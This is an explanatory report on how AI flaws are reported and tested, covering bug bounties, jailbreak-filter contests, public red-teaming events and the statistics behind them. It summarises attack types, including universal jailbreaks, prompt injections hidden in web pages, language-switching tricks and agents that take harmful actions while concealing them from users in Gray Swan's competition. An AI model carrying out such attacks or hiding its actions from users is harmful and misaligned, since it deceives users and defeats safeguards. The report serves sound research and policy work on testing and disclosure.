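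When a flaw is transferable, meaning it affects several developers' systems, the researcher has to warn every company. One example is the image prompt that worked on both ChatGPT and Grok. During the *FLARE-AI* project, researchers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report such flaws. The answer was often to file several reports, each on a different form. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

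Flaws also pass from a model to the products that other companies build with it. For example, a company that sells a health chatbot to clinics may use a model from OpenAI that it can't retrain itself. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or say which model they use, so that researchers know whom to contact.

### Three proposals and a shared form

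Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, made three proposals for AI flaws based on the practice in software security. The paper has 34 authors from security, machine learning, law, social science and policy. They want:

- standard flaw reports and shared rules of conduct for researchers, so that companies can more easily reproduce findings and decide which are urgent
- disclosure programs at every developer of general-purpose AI, covering a broad range of flaws and including a legal safe harbor
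- shared infrastructure that sends each report to everyone the flaw may affect

The proposals depend on one another. A standard form has limited use if it reaches only one of five affected companies, and a system for distributing reports helps little if recipients reject anything that isn't a security vulnerability.

*FLARE-AI*, which shares several authors with the 2025 paper, is an attempt to build the form and the distribution system. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and AI incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic already had reporting channels.

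The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, as this selection shows:

| Reporting system | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's disclosure program | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
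| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |

Short forms bring in more reports, while long ones give the recipient enough detail to act. But even a long form can leave out important questions. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a researcher has published the flaw or is about to, because that affects how quickly they must respond. Only CERT's and Google's forms included this question.

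FLARE-AI's form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept a submission. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions follow. Reporters must fill in six fields and can complete up to 30. They can download the report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or send it to any of several dozen developers, government agencies and databases.

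FLARE-AI has a public demonstration site, and several organizations have committed to receive its reports. CERT, MITRE, Hugging Face (which hosts downloadable models), the AI Incident Database, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped develop it, though Longpre and colleagues don't claim that all eight have connected their systems to it. Security researchers tried early versions by using them to report real flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Most of the organizations they consulted were in North America and Europe, so they know less about what would help people elsewhere report flaws, such as a clinic worker in northern Nigeria who gets a wrong answer.

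### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty adds payment to a disclosure policy. Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make an AI agent forward a user's email to a stranger. The researcher can be paid only if the flaw is within the program's scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it covers. If it is, the company rates the flaw's severity by how much damage an attacker could do, how reliably the attack works and how many people it could harm, then pays the amount set for that severity. The program's rules also determine when the researcher may publish, if at all. The company usually makes all these decisions, even though it has an interest in paying little and looking safe.

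Piao and colleagues took 264 AI companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bounty platforms, company websites and standard contact files for their flaw-reporting policies. They found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a policy without payment, 8% gave only a contact address and 36% had no public channel. Companies that sell data science platforms were the most likely to have no public channel, at 68%, compared with 8% of companies that develop AI models.

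Only 46 of the 264 companies explained how to report AI flaws. Another 115 accepted reports but didn't address AI, and 103 either refused reports about AI or had no reporting channel. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports about it. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, fixed a flaw that let an attacker's text run code through its agent, even though its policy had no rule on AI flaws. But a researcher reading that policy couldn't have known in advance that the company would accept the report.

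Judging by the rewards they offer, most companies seem to treat AI flaws like any others. Of the 33 bug bounties with published rewards for AI flaws, 20 offered the same amounts as for ordinary software flaws. Nine generally offered more for AI flaws and four offered less, but none offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious software vulnerability.

Companies have also been slow to add AI flaws to their policies. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copies a model through its answers, but no company stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was shorter for attacks on chatbots. Piao and colleagues caution that companies may have accepted some of these reports earlier under general rules, or fixed the flaws after internal tests.

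### Anthropic's tests of its jailbreak filters

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports unusually detailed results from two contests. The contests tested whether new filters could stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to every question on a fixed list. "Universal" refers to the questions, so a universal jailbreak for Claude may still fail on other companies' models.

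Anthropic first invited independent testers to attack a prototype over two months, with a top reward of $15,000. Testers tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so it would have been hard to use in a real product.

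In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four entrants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four winning entries $55,000 in total, including prizes it hadn't originally offered.

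Later rounds have been less open. In May 2025 Anthropic ran another bounty for invited testers, then moved them to a new program testing the same kind of filter. It said limiting the number of participants let it respond quickly to submissions.

### Bounties at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI began a series of biology bounties in July 2025 with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), on the ChatGPT agent. They also ask for a universal jailbreak, but OpenAI selects the participants and requires them to sign nondisclosure agreements. The terms come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and the July 2026 announcement by OpenAI (2026) that the bounty would become permanent:

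| Round | System tested | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000 |
| From July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not announced | $50,000 |

OpenAI didn't report in these announcements how many people took part in earlier rounds or whether anyone won. It also gave no reason for doubling the reward. Perhaps nobody had claimed the old one, or OpenAI wanted more experienced applicants.

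OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty mainly covers harmful actions by AI agents but also accepts reports of ways to evade account bans. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To qualify, an attack that uses text to hijack someone's agent must work at least half the time. This rule makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some serious flaws. An attack that worked one time in ten wouldn't qualify, even though someone who used it on 1,000 people would succeed about 100 times.

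Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. The highest base reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini or Search. Bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program doesn't pay for jailbreaks or harmful content, though Google encourages people to report them.

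Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that users should report harmful content through each product's feedback button. The button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need for the "long-term, model-wide safety training" that such problems require. This is a sensible way to report one bad reply, but it works less well for a researcher who has asked 200 questions in two languages and found a pattern, because the evidence lies in the comparison between replies.

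By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws. Across all its bounties, it paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* also describes an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo that April, where participants filed over 70 reports and earned more than $400,000. If the $430,000 includes that event, almost all of it went to invited participants.

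### What an unclaimed prize proves

Anthropic's two contests suggest that an unclaimed prize can be weak evidence of a system's security, though a company may be tempted to present it as proof. The public found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a group that spent 3,000 hours would find none about 44% of the time, so the 183 invited testers' failure to find one doesn't show that the prototype was stronger than the version the public defeated. The contests also had different questions, participants and rules, so a direct comparison would be unreliable even with more data.

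The rewards may have been too low. If one person had won the $15,000 in the first contest, the reward would have averaged at most $5 per hour of participants' time. The $55,000 from the public challenge averaged about $15 an hour. Some people take part for the challenge or recognition, but an experienced security tester could earn far more from ordinary contracts. A criminal who wanted to use or sell a jailbreak might value it at more than the prize.

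A narrow scope can have the same effect. OpenAI's April 2026 bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in the Codex desktop app, so an unclaimed prize would have been little evidence about the model on ChatGPT's website. If a contest requires answers to all ten questions, a jailbreak that answers nine may also miss the main reward, even though it could be dangerous.

A claimed prize is stronger evidence, because it proves that at least one bypass exists, but it can still exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's public challenge graded each answer immediately, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and closed gaps as it found them.

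Automated tests can cover far more attempts than human testers can. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude with and without the revised filters. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which still left about 440 successful prompts. That test measured how often individual prompts worked. A universal jailbreak was much harder to find because it had to work on every question. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, the equivalent of one chip running for 80 years. Human testers are still needed, because a program may keep trying variations on methods its designers already know.

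Companies could make bounty results more informative by publishing the number of participants, their experience, the hours they spent and how close they came to succeeding. They could also plant a few known weaknesses in the system before the contest. Finding no other weaknesses would be reassuring if participants had found eight of ten planted ones, but would mean very little if they had found only one.

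### Who decides whether a jailbreak is serious

In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, while the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content, Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. Anthropic was judging a claim about its own product using logs that nobody else could check, though it may well have been right.

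Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no consistent way to judge jailbreaks and began working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026). The draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that Anthropic published runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four things:

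- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily other people could discover it

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect the vulnerability. The scale therefore measures a jailbreak's effect on the world, so the score for the same model behavior can rise or fall.

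Publishing a jailbreak can also raise its score, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret counts as hard to discover. Anthropic can raise the final rating if it thinks the formula underestimates the danger, but can't lower it. This should make it harder for the company to dismiss an embarrassing report, although Anthropic still assigns the four scores. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne program where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Neither the scale nor the program covers dangerous medical advice, which needs a measure of harm to patients instead of benefit to attackers.

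### Whether bounties buy silence

OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 biology bounties cover all prompts, replies, findings and communications. A tester who won nothing still couldn't describe what happened. One who found a serious weakness could collect $25,000 but couldn't tell the public if OpenAI failed to repair it. The announcements give no end date for the secrecy, whereas ordinary coordinated disclosure has a deadline that puts pressure on the company.

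The best defense of this secrecy is that a working jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone kill many people, and it may remain dangerous after 90 days if OpenAI can't fully remove the underlying weakness. An academic can also decline the agreement and test the public product, though testing it without an invitation may break OpenAI's usage policy.

This defense justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not the results. Anthropic published the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of successes without publishing its testers' exact prompts. OpenAI could do the same after each round. It could also let testers say publicly whether they had reported a serious flaw and whether the company had told them it was fixed. A trusted outsider, such as a government institute, could confirm the fix.

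### Whether payment steers testers away from common harms

Piao and colleagues compared bounty policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content (26%) and misinformation (15%) made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Some companies focused largely on model theft and on inputs slightly altered to fool a model, which together accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

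The incident figures are a rough guide, because the database relies heavily on news reports and public submissions. Journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot spreading a false story about a politician than a quiet theft of data. Incident counts also don't measure severity, and one biological attack could do more damage than thousands of offensive replies. Companies therefore have good reason to pay for reports of some rare flaws. They can also argue that bounties are for finding problems they can verify and repair, and that paying for every false statement by a chatbot would be very expensive without making later answers more accurate.

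These arguments against paying for individual bad answers don't apply to paying for a careful measurement. A developer could offer researchers a fixed fee to compare health advice in English and Hausa, using questions and scoring rules that both sides agreed on beforehand. Because the fee wouldn't depend on how well the model did, the researchers would have no financial reason to exaggerate. Piao and colleagues more modestly recommend that companies at least give people a dedicated way to report harmful content, track the trends, and share data with outside researchers.

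### The flood of AI-generated reports

Generative AI has made it much easier to write a convincing report, whether or not the flaw exists. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free data-transfer program built into many other products. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had considered its bounty a success since 2019. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that the project was receiving about two reports a week. About 20% were "AI slop", or worthless machine-generated text, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities, so the volunteers had to read some 20 reports to find one real flaw. In slides from 2026, Stenberg put the share of AI slop at 30% to 70%, but said the exact rate is hard to assess.

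Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about free software. A form that asked people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended its bounty in January 2026, saying that payment gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The project still accepts unpaid reports.

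AI has also helped curl. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, and the project works with companies that use AI to analyze code. People who check the AI's findings before sending them save the maintainers from having to do it.

Larger organizations have had the same trouble. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source software bounty, which is separate from its AI bounty (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, some of which described bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027 (BriefTea, *Google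 paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*).

Fake reports could be a greater problem for AI flaws than for software. A curl developer can run the code and see whether it fails, but an invented conversation with a chatbot looks like a real one, and a real flaw that appears in 2% of answers may not show up when the company checks. The company can search its logs if it knows which account the reporter used, but an independent database has no such records. Anonymous reports are harder to check because nobody can ask the sender for details, and nobody can block a sender who keeps submitting nonsense.

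The ways of reducing the number of reports all exclude some honest testers. Invitation-only programs save reviewers time, but they favor people the company already knows of. A refundable deposit would discourage mass submissions, but it would also discourage people with little money. Requiring hundreds of repeated attempts would improve the evidence, but a nurse who saw one dangerous answer in Hausa might lack the time or skill to collect it.

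FLARE-AI could make the flood of reports worse, because it allows anonymous reports and can send one submission to dozens of recipients. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the system without proper access controls. One solution would be for a coordinator such as CERT to reproduce each finding before forwarding it, so that each developer wouldn't have to. The nurse could then submit a single answer and leave the repeated tests to the coordinator. The coordinator would need permission to test every major model, reviewers who could read languages such as Hausa, and steady funding from outside the companies whose models it tested.

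## Public red-teaming events

A public red-teaming event brings many testers together for a few hours, days or weeks and gives them set tasks, such as making a chatbot reveal a secret password. Most people who claim bug bounties, by contrast, work alone and in their own time. Developers taking part in an event agree beforehand to allow acts that their terms normally forbid, including jailbreaks. The event is therefore a temporary safe harbor, but it covers only the registered participants, the systems provided and the techniques that the organizers allow. A participant who later repeated a successful prompt from an ordinary account would probably be breaking the company's usage policy.

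### From single prompts to flaw reports

The format became widely known in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to the organizers' figures in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models there from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

Participants had 50 minutes to work on 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. One task was to make a model falsely claim a qualification, such as a therapist's license. Anyone who tried all 21 had less than two and a half minutes per task on average, so the format favored prompts that worked quickly. The organizers' full report came out the following year, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its summary.

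*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, called the 2024 event at DEF CON "less flashy and more procedural". According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants wrote 200 flaw reports over two days about OLMo, a downloadable model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, the filter that screened its conversations. Participants had to show that the system broke a claim in its documentation, which the organizers had deliberately made too ambitious; one bad answer was not enough. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether each flaw was important, well supported and inconsistent with the documentation.

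The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they showed a single example of a known problem. To keep people interested, it began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a general failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, so the panel stopped paying for single prompts at the end of the first day, which frustrated one security engineer who had relied on them. After several talks with the panel, the engineer learned to demonstrate general failures and earned $2,350 of the $7,400 the event paid out.

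McGregor and colleagues published their account two months later, with an unusually clear record of what the developer changed. A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the panel updated the documentation to exclude that use. The change warns careful users, but the model can still give the advice. The panel also found a mistake in its own setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the reply itself, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this setting, so they couldn't tell which part of the system they had defeated. They also reported jailbreaks that the developer hadn't known about and planned to use in improving later versions.

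### Exercises with governments

In September and October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, on an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a television guide reveal spoilers.

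The exercise was part of a larger pilot called ARIA, which covered seven applications from five organizations. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, the assessment combined annotations of the conversations with questionnaires that testers filled in. NIST published the pilot's report in November 2025, about a year after the online exercise ended.

In October 2024 Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held a smaller exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, but the report on it never appeared. Kennedy and colleagues say the testers came from the 30 highest scorers in the online exercise and four companies submitted systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes an investigation by WIRED, puts the number of participants at around 40. Over two days the participants found 139 new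 ways to get around the systems' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups in response to prompts in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report never came out, but its only evidence of the reason is the timing, January 2025. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden. Company representatives attended the exercise and could have learned of the flaws there, but other developers and the public could not.

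Singapore published its results faster. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence tested four models, including Claude and Llama, for cultural stereotypes in November and December 2024, and IMDA released its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) the following February. The 54 participants who attended in person came from nine Asian countries and had expertise in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Another 308 people took part online. The organizers told participants to write like ordinary users instead of trying to trick the models. One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which the participant flagged as racial stereotyping.

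At the in-person event, participants flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. They accepted 49.2% of the flagged answers in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. The difference may partly reflect the judges, because staff linked to IMDA scored the English answers while each country's own annotator scored the others. Participants also used different prompts in the English and regional-language parts. IMDA calls the results indicative.

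IMDA also found that 86.1% of the accepted examples needed only one prompt. However, participants earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one point for succeeding with three, so they had a strong reason to look for biases that appeared immediately. IMDA scored examples this way because it wanted short ones for automated tests.

For its second challenge, in January 2026, IMDA invited more than 80 people from 14 countries to extract hidden codes from simulated applications. A participant either had the right code or didn't, so nobody had to decide whether an answer was harmful. Everyone received the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language, with three hours for the whole challenge. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), published in June, gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

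| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request through its wording or language | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Altering or encoding the text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appealing to authority or social norms | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

In regional languages, the applications were much weaker against altered text than in English, but they resisted social appeals better. A safeguard's overall success rate in a language can therefore hide large differences between kinds of attack. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and over an hour to extract data in English, but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This result comes from one person, who may have learned something from one version of the task that helped with the other.

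### Competitions to attack AI agents

The largest events now concern AI agents, which can act for a user, for example by sending email or buying goods. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated situations, such as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. The agents ran on 22 models whose names the organizers hid. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Automated judges scored the attempts first, and government experts could review the decision if a participant appealed.

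Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly into the chat. The overall success rate depends on what is counted. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, but the paper reports an average of 12.7%, probably because it counts user sessions, which can contain several attempts.

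Gray Swan's next competition tested whether participants could get an agent to do something harmful without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, a program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read. An AI judge then checked whether the agent's final reply concealed it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

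The organizers gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and gave British and American government institutes the complete data. They published only 95 attacks, all of which targeted the downloadable model Qwen and had not worked on any closed model. Withholding the rest limits misuse but makes the results harder for other researchers to check. Independent checks would be valuable because employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, co-wrote the paper.

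### Why a success rate is not a failure rate

The 8.5% figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro does not measure how often it fails at the tasks people give it. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of its answers to plainly worded questions about tuberculosis treatment, but in 20% of its answers when a patient mentions a friend who stopped treatment early and recovered. If only 1% of patients mention such a friend, about 0.3% of all answers in ordinary use are dangerous.

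Now 100 people at an event try to get the dangerous advice. Each begins with ten plain questions, and their 1,000 attempts produce about one success. Then someone tries the story about the friend, and everyone else copies it. The story works one time in five, so each person needs about five attempts to succeed. The final rate depends on what they do next:

| What participants do | Attempts | Dangerous answers | Success rate |
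|---|---|---|---|
| Never discover the story | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Copy the story and stop after one success | 1,500 | 101 | 6.7% |
| Copy the story and use it 50 times each | 6,000 | 1,001 | 16.7% |

The chatbot is the same in every row, but the event underestimates the danger to patients if nobody discovers the story and overestimates it more than twentyfold if everyone copies it. Paying for every success instead of only the first increases the overestimate.

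Participants in the Gray Swan competition described by Dziemian and colleagues also reused attacks that worked. One person contributed a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Participants could choose which scenarios to attack and switch between models at any time.

Participants also knew more than a real attacker usually would, because they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-step attack. The rates don't cover attackers who adapt over several exchanges. They also don't measure how often people attack these agents in practice, which is needed to estimate the harm to users.

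*ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, from NIST's pilot, distinguishes red teaming, which tests whether people can induce an application to break its rules, from field testing, which examines what happens in regular use. A developer would need field testing or a representative sample of its logs to learn how often patients receive dangerous advice.

### What the results can prove

A confirmed success proves that a flaw exists, even if it took thousands of attempts to find, but the attack may not work reliably. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time.

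One successful attack in Khmer shows that a safeguard can fail in that language, but showing that it fails more often than in English requires a fairer comparison. Organizers could translate the same prompts into both languages, repeat each one equally often, and have bilingual judges score the answers without knowing which model gave them. They could also randomly assign half of the participants to start in each language, so that practice wouldn't favor either language.

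Competitions can support rankings of models if the organizers save the attacks and run the same ones on every model. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 successful attacks, and the ranking changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done worst in the competition, failed 45% of the time, less often than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Claude Opus 4.5 still did best, at 2.5%. Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, failed 16% of the time, although the test can't show why it did better than its predecessor.

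Even this comparison slightly favors models that did well the first time. The saved set included up to nine attacks per scenario that had already worked on each model, so a model that participants had rarely defeated faced fewer attacks designed for it. Only 44 of the saved attacks had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A fairer ranking would test each model only on attacks saved from successes against other models. Claude Opus 4.5 would probably still rank highly, because none of the attacks that had defeated Qwen3 VL worked on it. The attacks that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

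The ranking also applies only to the versions tested. The organizers turned off reasoning before answering in most models, to make the comparison fairer to models that lack it. Customers who leave reasoning on may get different results. The team could compare only one model with and without reasoning, the Chinese model Kimi K2, and it resisted attacks somewhat better with reasoning on.

### Publicity and quick tricks

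Some critics think public events mainly help companies and governments look responsible. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming should not be a hunt for clever "gotcha" flags, and that it becomes a performance without a process for acting on the findings. The paper also criticizes testers for concentrating on the model and neglecting how people and institutions use it.

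The 2023 DEF CON event was an obvious target for this criticism. The White House sponsored it, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) presented it on the White House website alongside the president's efforts to manage the risks of AI. Months before the full findings came out, the companies had already received credit for opening their models to testing. But publicity can be useful, since a company may find it harder to refuse outside testing after its competitors have publicly accepted it.

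Evidence about whether developers fix reported vulnerabilities gives the critics more support. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that developers' public responses to research on red teaming and jailbreaks were generally muted, and that most of the reported vulnerabilities persisted. In one exception, OpenAI made an attack on ChatGPT less effective, but it also changed its terms to forbid the attack. It acted only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after they warned the company. The review covers research papers and predates most of the events described here, so it can't show whether developers respond better to findings from events they helped to organize.

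Short contests are also poorly suited to finding some social harms. If a hiring tool scored women's applications slightly lower than identical ones from men, no single score would look wrong, and a participant with 50 minutes would be unlikely to notice the pattern. Detecting it would take hundreds of matched applications, and judging its effects would require knowing how employers use the scores. At the 2024 DEF CON event, most reports concerned ways around safeguards, even though the rules also rewarded participants for showing that harmless-looking answers contradicted the documentation.

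Singapore's first challenge shows that organizers can direct attention to social harms by choosing different participants and rules. Its organizers recruited people who knew the local stereotypes and gave bonus points for finding several kinds of bias. Some participants still used quick tricks, such as forcing a model to say which of two ethnic or religious groups was more likely to commit a crime. The report notes that the model may have picked whichever group was named first. Reversing the order of the names would have tested this.

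Organizers reply that these events bring a wider range of people into testing. Kennedy and colleagues argue that companies' own teams often rely on the developers' idea of harm. They say public exercises include people who understand local norms, and give small companies testing they might not be able to afford. Several of these authors work for Humane Intelligence, which runs such exercises, so they have an interest in the argument.

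There is some evidence that public events bring in more kinds of people. The organizers of the 2023 event planned to include 120 community college students, according to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*. Michigan Public (2023) reported on one student, David Karnowski, who went to the conference specifically for the AI challenge. However, a more varied group may not produce more varied findings. McGregor and colleagues thought their panel managed to judge every report partly because the hackers had such similar experience. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results.

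Open entry may therefore be most useful for finding talented testers whom companies would never have thought to invite. NIST's online exercise worked this way when its top scorers went on to CAMLIS. For harms that depend on local knowledge, organizers would do better to recruit specific people, as Singapore did, because even a very large crowd at an American hacker conference might not include any Khmer speakers.

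Organizers could also take two steps before an event starts to reduce the risk that it is only for show. They could set a publication date that neither the sponsors nor a government partner can postpone, except for details that would help attackers, and require each developer to say publicly, within a few months, which confirmed flaws it has fixed and why it has not fixed the others.

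## Whether outside testers catch what companies miss

Most outside tests have no organizer. A doctor in New York, a linguist in Nigeria and a film artist may all find flaws in the same company's products without knowing of one another or sharing a plan, employer or sponsor. The main argument for protecting these people is that they overlook different things than the company's staff do, so they catch flaws the staff miss.

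Social media platforms that first relied on their own engineers to judge harmful content often underestimated the harm to women and to racial and sexual minorities, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). Majumdar and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies have a similar weakness, because most employees who do red teaming know little about language, culture, history or law. But outside testers may have some of the same gaps in knowledge.

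### Why different testers matter more than extra ones

Suppose three testers each miss 30% of a system's flaws. If their misses are independent, meaning that one tester missing a flaw doesn't change the chance that another will, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that all three testers miss the same 15% of flaws, perhaps because those flaws appear only in Hausa and none of the testers speaks it. Each tester still misses 30% overall, which means missing about 17.6% of the other flaws (15 out of every 85). The share that all three miss is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176³, or about 15.5%, nearly six times the earlier share.

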